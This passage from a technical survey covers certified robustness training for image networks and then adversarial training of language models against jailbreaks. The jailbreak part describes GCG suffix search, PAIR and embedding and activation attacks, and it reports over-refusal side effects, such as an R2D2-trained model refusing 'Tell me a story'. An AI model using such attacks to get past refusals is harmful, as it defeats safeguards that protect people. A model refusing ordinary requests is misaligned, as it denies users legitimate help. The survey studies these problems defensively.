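*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack missing an input that fools the network. In a small MNIST network that seemed robust, 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts failed to change the classification of a handwritten eight at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change within that radius that made the network classify the eight as a two.

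### The interval loss

The simplest version uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. At the output, this gives a lower limit $\underline{z}_y$ for the score of the correct class and an upper limit $\overline{z}_j$ for the score of each wrong class $j$. The training loss is the cross-entropy of this pessimistic set of scores:

$$L_{\text{IBP}}(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{\,\overline{z}_j - \underline{z}_y}\Big).$$

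The interval loss is the cross-entropy computed from the lower bound on the correct score and the upper bounds on the wrong scores. No allowed input has a higher loss, because cross-entropy rises when a wrong score rises or the correct score falls. For example, if there are two classes, the correct score is at least 2.0 and the wrong score is at most 1.5, the interval loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.47$. This is below $\log 2$, the loss when the two scores are equal, so the input is provably robust.

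Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound by merging the last linear layer with the comparison between classes. Suppose the correct class has score $h_1 + h_2$ and the wrong class has score $h_1$, with $h_1$ between 0 and 3 and $h_2$ between 1 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives a correct-class score of at least 1 and a wrong-class score of at most 3, so the correct class might trail by as much as 2. Subtracting the scores first leaves $h_2$, so the correct class always leads by at least 1.

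The weight update is simpler than in adversarial training. The interval loss is an explicit function of the weights, so backpropagation can differentiate it directly (away from kinks), without Danskin's theorem or an inner search that could fail. Training is also fast. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with an earlier certified method based on linear bounds.

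Training on the interval loss from the start goes badly because the bounds of an untrained network are far too wide. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculate the excess width for networks with random Gaussian weights and no activation functions. With two layers and $d$ hidden units, the smallest box that contains all possible outputs is on average about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$ times as wide as the interval box, or 5.6% as wide for 500 hidden units. The ratio shrinks exponentially with depth, so with six such layers the interval box is more than 5,000 times too wide. The easiest way to lower such a bound may be to shrink the weights until the network's output no longer depends on its input.

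Gowal and colleagues therefore train on a mixture,

$$\kappa\,L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}(\theta,x,y),$$

and change it gradually. The radius $\varepsilon$ starts at zero, where the two losses are equal, and rises slowly to its target. Meanwhile, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to one half. They found the gradual increase of $\varepsilon$ necessary.

With this schedule, the crude method raised the record for certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at 0.3. Training had also adapted the network to the bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and a mixed-integer solver with ten minutes per image added only half a point. The method even gave a weak but non-trivial guarantee for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 6.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and 16% clean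 accuracy.

### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training against linear bounds works worse than training against intervals, even though linear bounds are usually much tighter. They trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound, at a radius of 0.3. The tightness score measures how much each bound can certify on one ordinarily trained network, and a higher score means a tighter bound.

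| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox: exact linear relations, intervals for unstable units | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP: intervals inside, linear bounds at the end | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ: two parallel lines per unstable unit | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN: lower line with slope 0 or 1, whichever fits better | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The cause must be the optimisation, at least for hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP on every network. hBox certifies at least as many inputs as IBP does with any weights that IBP training finds, so a perfect optimiser would never do worse with hBox than with IBP.

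Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds, one of which is discontinuity. For example, the unit $1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, has a true minimum of 1 for every weight $w$ between $-1$ and 1, and the interval bound is exact. CROWN chooses a lower line with slope 0 when $w \le 0$, which also gives 1. When $w$ is positive, it switches to slope 1, and the bound becomes $w$. Moving the weight from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.01. The gradient does not reflect this jump, and a large network has many such units.

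The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a straight line, an interval bound changes piecewise linearly, while the DeepZ bound is a ratio of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000, so the loss may have many poor local optima. The actual degree may be lower, but DeepZ was also far more sensitive than IBP in training runs.

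The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds. When they widened every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU layer, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0%. They then widened the intervals by amounts between 0 and 1 that jumped as the weights changed. These bounds were tighter, but with very frequent jumps the average certified accuracy fell to 57.0%. With few jumps it was 81.8%, so tightness does help when the loss has few discontinuities. Attempts to repair the existing linear bounds usually improved one property but worsened another, and none of the repaired bounds beat IBP.

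Smoothing the loss should help if its roughness is the problem. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. This average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. The method estimates the average's gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights, using 256 evaluations per update.

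Smoothing reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN on a small MNIST network at a radius of 0.1. IBP certified 91.2% and CROWN 90.0% with ordinary gradients, but with smoothing CROWN rose to 91.5% and IBP fell to 87.0%. A variant that needs less compute averages ordinary gradients at two shifted settings of the weights. It certified 59.3% on a larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for the best interval-based method on the same network.

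At the larger radius of 8/255, CROWN training with smoothing still did worse than plain IBP on a small CIFAR-10 network, with a certified accuracy of 22.2% compared to 25.7%. CROWN bounds also still take too much computation to use in training the seven-layer networks that have achieved the record results. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute.

The puzzle is also narrower than usually stated, because loose intervals have their clearest advantage at large $\ell_\infty$ radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues already found that IBP did worse than the older linear-bound method, the only setting in their study where this happened. In the experiments of Balauca and colleagues at that radius, CROWN without smoothing certified 53.2% on a five-layer network, against 45.4% for IBP. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*,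 De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) likewise found that tighter bounds did better at small $\ell_\infty$ radii and against $\ell_2$ attacks.

### What interval training does to a network

Mao and colleagues measured how tight interval bounds are in trained networks for very small changes to the input. They define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box containing the outputs, divided by the width of the interval box. A value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.977 after IBP training and 0.007 after PGD training, which means the PGD-trained network's intervals were about 140 times too wide.

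A two-layer linear network has exact intervals only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, so that none cancel. If no weight is zero, such a network cannot even rotate two values by 45 degrees, because a rotation's signs do not meet this requirement. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, training can set only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs freely, or 19 of 100 when $d=10$.

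This restriction helps explain why IBP-trained networks do poorly on clean images, and it also suggests a better architecture. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the layers kept helping, but by less each time.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training with exact intervals lowers accuracy so much that a network might do better with bounds only tight enough for a strong verifier to prove its robustness. The leading methods since about 2022 do this by combining an attack with interval bounds.

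SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) first runs PGD. It then draws a small box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around the attacked input, shifted inwards if necessary to stay inside the allowed set, and computes the interval loss over that box alone. With $\lambda = 1$ this is IBP, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is PGD training. MTL-IBP adds the two losses instead:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

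Neither loss is a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The earlier one-dimensional loss has a peak of height 1 at $\delta = -1$ and one of height 2 at $\delta = 1$. Suppose PGD stops at the lower peak. With $\lambda = 0.1$, SABR bounds the loss only for $\delta$ between $-1$ and $-0.8$, and gets 1. MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ mixes the attack's value of 1 with the interval bound of 4, and gets 1.3. Both are below the true maximum of 2. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the worst-case loss is low, and the guarantee comes entirely from running a verifier on the finished network.

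Training without a proven bound improves results at small radii. The table shows results from Mao and colleagues for the same four-layer design on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Propagation tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |

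At a radius of 2/255, SABR's intervals were more than five times too wide, but it certified more images than IBP because the verifier could still prove robustness despite the loose intervals. At 8/255, SABR, like IBP, needed almost exact intervals, and the two had practically the same certified accuracy. The size of the box that training propagates largely determines how tight the intervals are, whatever the radius of the threat model.

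AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. A PGD-trained teacher supplies its class probabilities $p_{\text{teacher}}$ on the clean image, and the student learns to reproduce them on the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\hat\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

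The teacher and student have the same architecture, and PGD attacks only the student. Apart from a constant, the first term is the adversarial training loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. These soft labels give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the student's loss is lowest when the first class's score exceeds the second's by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling however far the correct class's score rises above the others. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the objective smoother.

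The weight on the interval loss, $\alpha$, can be small. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives clean and certified accuracy for seven-layer ReLU networks, except SortNet, which has its own design. Melis and colleagues collected the figures in the first six rows. CC-DIST is another distillation method, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. The last two rows are from Kaulen and colleagues, who used an automatic search to retune the settings of older methods.

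| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean / certified (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean / certified (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
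| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the first five methods in every column, but by small margins. At 8/255 it leads plain IBP by about half a percentage point, roughly one standard error for a test on 10,000 images. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% and AD-CERT 93.98%.

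The comparison with CC-DIST also depends on who tuned the methods. When Melis and colleagues trained both themselves with the same teacher at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-DIST 59.8%. The original CC-DIST result was 64.6%, so most of that gap may reflect settings that did not suit CC-DIST.

Poor tuning had distorted comparisons for years. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, and looked for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy rather than a single best method. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, gained the most at 2/255. Its clean accuracy rose from 67.6% to 76.3%, and its certified accuracy from 57.1% to 60.9%. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from clean loss to interval loss, which researchers had dropped. With good settings, SABR tended to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the strongest guarantees.

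Progress at large radii has stalled. Every method in the study reached a similar certified accuracy at 8/255, and some of the best combinations used older methods. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks in this setting has risen only from 32.0% to 35.8% since 2018.

Many published figures are also too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. Every set of results at 2/255, and nearly every set at 8/255, was worse than the one tuned on test images. Their own headline numbers, including the retuned rows above, were tuned on test images and share this bias. The bias overstates how many new images a network would be robust on, but the proof for any single image remains valid.

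### Networks with a built-in limit

SortNet does better at 8/255 because it gets its bound differently. It is 1-Lipschitz in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so changing every input value by at most $\varepsilon$ changes every output score by at most $\varepsilon$. The correct score can fall by $\varepsilon$ while a wrong score rises by $\varepsilon$, so the prediction is provably robust if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$ on the clean image. At 8/255, a margin above 0.063 is enough, and checking it takes one ordinary pass through the network.

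Such networks use units that measure distances. A simple unit outputs $\max_i |x_i - w_i|$, the $\ell_\infty$ distance between its input and a stored vector $w$. By the triangle inequality, this distance cannot change by more than the input does. Stacking layers of these units preserves the limit, so the bound does not loosen with depth the way interval bounds do in ordinary networks.

The limit holds for any weights, but training is difficult because the gradient of a maximum depends on only one input value at a time, so most weights get no gradient from a given example. SortNet is also much weaker at small radii, certifying eight points less than AD-CERT at 2/255 and ten points less on TinyImageNet.

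### Comparison with adversarial training on equal terms

Comparing 36% certified accuracy with a record of about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of training, because the two figures measure different things. The record also required much larger networks and vast numbers of generated images. A fairer test attacks both kinds of network with the same method.

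In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare PGD training with four certified methods, which train on proven bounds, using the same architecture throughout. On CIFAR-10, even the best certified method had up to 25 percentage points more error than PGD training on clean images and up to 15 points more under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The one exception was MNIST under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the best certified method had lower error under attack than PGD training.

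De Bartolomeis and colleagues then varied the problem to see what widens the gap. One test used artificial data on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with one class on each. The gap grew with the attack radius and shrank as the distance between the spheres increased. In another test, the attacker could move inputs only along a few random directions. Allowing more directions at the same radius raised the gap under attack to as much as 45 points. They attribute these effects to unstable units, for which linear bounds are loosest.

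Their study did not include the methods that mix attacks with bounds, and those methods have closed much of the gap. Melis and colleagues report AutoAttack results for each AD-CERT student and its PGD-trained teacher.

| Data and radius | Teacher under AutoAttack (%) | Student under AutoAttack (%) | Student, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.4 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
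| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.2 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

On the colour images, the students were two to five points less accurate under attack than their teachers, but the verifier could produce proofs only for the students. Accuracy on clean images fell more, dropping from 73.6% to 53.7% at 8/255. The teachers are small networks trained without extra images, so this comparison does not show how much certification would reduce accuracy at the scale of the best adversarially trained networks.

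Certified training does not always lose under attack, as the earlier result of De Palma and colleagues with pure IBP at large radii shows.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network's layers altogether. It turns a network $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

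The guarantee applies to $g$, not to $f$. Suppose that $f$ gives class $A$ on a share $p_A > \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that $g$ then answers $A$ for every change to the input with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

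The proof needs no information about the network's weights or layers. Moving the input by $\delta$ shifts all the noisy copies by $\delta$. This does the most damage when the region where $f$ answers $A$ ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even then, a share $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$ of the copies still get the answer $A$. In the example, a shift of length 0.5 leaves $A$ with at least 61% of the vote. The worst-case share falls to one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 = R$.

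Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it. A small sample of noisy copies picks the candidate class, and a fresh, larger sample gives a lower confidence limit for its share of the vote. If 900 out of 1,000 copies vote for $A$, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.867, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. The certificate is statistical, with a probability of at most 0.1% per input that the sampling produces a false one. If the limit is below one half, the method returns no prediction.

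Certifying a large radius requires many noisy copies of the input. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is at most 1.23 even if all 1,000 copies agree, and using 100,000 copies raises that limit only to 1.9. Jovanović and colleagues note that classifying so many copies for each prediction makes smoothing unsuitable for some applications, although smoothing scales to larger networks than methods based on layer bounds.

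The radius is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well, so training usually adds Gaussian noise to the images. SmoothAdv, also from 2019, can improve on this through adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. It averages the network's predictions over several noise draws, uses the gradient of the loss on that average to alter the images, and trains on the results. A weak attack may leave $p_A$ lower than it could be, but the certificate is still valid because the theorem holds for whatever $p_A$ the sampling establishes.

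When the network is already confident, removing rare failures can increase the radius substantially. With $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 removes only nine failures per thousand copies but increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.55. Random noise seldom produces these failures during training, so *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses an attack to find them. For images that the network classifies confidently, the method draws several noise samples, searches a small $\ell_2$ ball around each for a worse one, and trains on the worst of all.

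Smoothing can certify much larger $\ell_2$ changes than training with layer bounds. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 because certified training gave trivial results at larger radii. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and four co-authors used smoothing to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They removed the noise from each noisy copy with a diffusion model, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither model had been trained for robustness.

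The guarantee is weak against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0013$. This is about a third of one step out of 255, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to record.

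## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Specially written prompts called jailbreaks can get around these refusals, so researchers have adapted adversarial training to text. Training still alternates between attacks and weight updates, but what the attacker may do and what counts as a failure are different for text.

### What changes when the input is text

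A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't shift a token by 8/255. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient shows how a tiny shift of the embedding would change the loss, but usually no token exists at the shifted point. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and PGD cannot search them directly.

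A norm ball can't describe the set of harmful prompts either, because a harmful request can have any wording or length, and changing one word can make it harmless. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts image attacks, which make bounded changes that preserve meaning, with jailbreaks, which can be any input. Training against image attacks therefore makes the network smoother, while training against jailbreaks restricts what the model may output.

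The failure here is a harmful reply rather than a wrong label, so each reply has to be judged. The HarmBench classifier, a language model, agrees with human judgements about 93% of the time. Gradient-based attacks need a simpler objective, usually raising the probability of one particular harmful reply $\hat y$. This objective is another surrogate, because many other replies would also be harmful.

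The easiest way for a language model to resist every jailbreak is to refuse every request, much as the smallest networks trained by Mądry and colleagues gave every digit the same label. Most methods therefore also train on ordinary conversations, and a fair test has to include harmless requests.

### Searching for token sequences

R2D2, the training method of Mazeika and colleagues, generates attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which optimises a string of tokens. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on about 500 of them and keeps the best. For a model with 7 billion weights, one search takes 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

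Mazeika and colleagues made this affordable with an idea from free adversarial training. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. Each of the 500 weight updates took eight prompts from the pool, improved them by five GCG steps against the current model, and then lowered the loss

$$-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid \hat x) \;+\; L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

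where $\hat x$ is the attacked prompt. The first term pushes the model away from the harmful reply, the second pulls it towards a fixed refusal, and the third trains it on ordinary conversations. Every 50 updates, they replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running 4,000 full searches from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

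### Attacking the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) returned to norm-ball attacks by changing the embeddings instead of the tokens. The attack shifts the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt, within a small $\ell_2$ ball, to make the harmful reply more probable. For most of the larger models, the radius was 5% of the average embedding norm. The attack takes ten gradient steps, and the weight update then lowers a loss much like R2D2's.

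One attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2's whole training run takes at least 299 times as much computation as theirs, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2. With the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, the factor would be about 75.

A second version, CAPO, does without the ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful reply towards the refusal:

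$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},$$

where $y$ is the refusal and $p_0$ is the original model. The loss is $(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is $h = 2$, so the odds of refusing should rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The loss grows again beyond that point, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

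The embedding ball does not contain the attacks that matter in practice, because a jailbreak that adds tokens makes the prompt longer, and shifting the existing embeddings cannot do that. Only experiments can show whether the training transfers to real jailbreaks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed it from only about four models. Better evidence is that the same training without attacks gave almost no protection, while training with even a one-step attack cut GCG's success against a small model by 62.5 percentage points. They tested the one-step version only against GCG, so they could have missed a collapse like catastrophic overfitting.

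MixAT (2025) adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT improves on embedding attacks alone, with a similar running time.

### Attacking hidden activations

The attack can also change the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reason that a prompt that triggers a failure may be very hard to find, while a small change to the activations may produce the same failure. They do not assume that a real attacker could change the activations directly. Their attack raises the loss on the desired output.

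Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aim the attack at a specific harmful reply. If $\ell$ stands for the activations that a prompt produces and $g_\theta$ for the rest of the network, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(\ell+\delta),\,\hat y\big).$$

The attack uses PGD to perturb four layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation in each layer, and changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens. Training then updates the weights to favour the harmless reply under these perturbations. When combined with embedding attacks, the method needed nine times as many passes as training on refusals alone. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as the combined method, but only about 36 times as many processor-hours.

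The ball around the activations can include states that no prompt produces and miss states that some jailbreak produces. Low loss throughout the ball would therefore not prove that the model resists every prompt.

### Training an attacker alongside the defender

A language model can also write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, then answers the rewritten request. In each role it reasons in private before it writes, and a separate classifier judges the outcome.

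Half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker gains if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, and the defender's reward for the outcome is the negative of the attacker's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the shared weights to raise both roles' rewards. A training run took two to four hours on four processors.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. One tactic eventually made up 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. A defender that improves too quickly is also a problem, because an attacker that never succeeds has little to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker in advance to keep the defender from dominating.

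### Attack success, usefulness and refusals

The table compares models before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and AutoDAN is an attack that searches for whole prompts. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and AlpacaEval gives the share of wins against another model. Xhonneux et al. measured the results in the first two rows. Sheshadri et al. and Liu et al. each measured their own methods.

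| Training attack | Model | Attack success (%) | Usefulness | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search (R2D2) | Zephyr 7B | GCG 75 → 0; PAIR 87.5 → 60 | MT-Bench 7.28 → 5.74 | 100 → 42.5 |
| Embeddings | Zephyr 7B | GCG 75 → 5; PAIR 87.5 → 10 | MT-Bench 7.28 → 5.51 | 100 → 99 |
| Embeddings and activations | Llama 3 8B | GCG 19.7 → 0.9; PAIR 8.9 → 3.3 | MMLU 63.8 → 61.3 | 100 → 99.8 |
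| Self-play | Qwen2.5 14B | PAIR 21.8 → 10.8; AutoDAN 17.0 → 10.5 | AlpacaEval 36.9 → 38.1 | 95.6 → 96.3 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the others use different models, harmful requests and judges. Even in those two rows, the R2D2 model started from an earlier version of the network, so its "before" figures describe a related model, not the one it started from.

In their own larger test, Mazeika and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 5.9% for R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. They found smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues report a PAIR success rate against R2D2 of 60% in their table but 40% in their text. Training on embedding attacks doesn't always protect well against other attacks either. For Mistral 7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%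 but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

The worst side effect of R2D2 was that the model refused harmless requests. It had learned to react to the phrasing of its training examples, most of which were direct commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal this because testers usually run them without the chat format that triggers the refusals.

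Embedding training has this problem too, although it barely shows in the table, where the test had only 40 requests (so 99% cannot be an exact figure). When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 exam questions to the models in chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308, the embedding-trained Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

The evidence conflicts on whether training against activation attacks makes models refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama 3 model still answered 99.8% of them. Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and found that the share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a Qwen model it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Liu and colleagues used a harder test, and they developed a competing method. But Sheshadri and colleagues themselves describe the training as difficult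 to tune, so a setting that works for one model may ruin another.

Self-play preserved usefulness best, partly because its rewards penalise needless refusals, but it reduced attack success less. Liu and colleagues' reported reduction of "up to 95%" comes from plain harmful requests, where Llama 3.1's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, down from 76%.

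On one set of jailbreaks, the original Qwen model failed 74.2% of the time. Training on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2% in about the same training time. Adapting the attacks to the current model therefore seems to provide a benefit that more training on old attacks does not.

All these results come from open models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They show that the loop works on language models, but they are weak evidence about much larger models.

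### Training on short attacks

Longer jailbreaks tend to be stronger, but searching for them takes more memory and time. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a request. They claim that training on suffixes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

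Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one layer and linear attention. It reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may move each of their inputs by a limited distance. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ attacked examples and the test uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the robust error is at most of the order of

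$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. An attack four times as long then needs training attacks only twice as long.

This bound is too loose to show that the model is robust. If $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a model that always outputs zero has an error of $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack. The full version of the bound is always at least $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$, four times that error. The theorem shows how an upper bound on the error scales, but the true error may scale differently.

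The experiments are more convincing. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% in every setting. For Vicuna, one of the five models, this training took about 14 hours, compared with 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

With GCG as the test attack, success rates correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ for all five models. This supports the trend that success rises with the test suffix length and falls with the training suffix length, but not the square root specifically, because many other formulas follow the same trend. For attacks other than GCG, the correlation was often absent. Longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR. Its success rate against Vicuna was 84% before adversarial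 training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same kind of theory to explain why training on embedding attacks helps against jailbreaks made of real tokens.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

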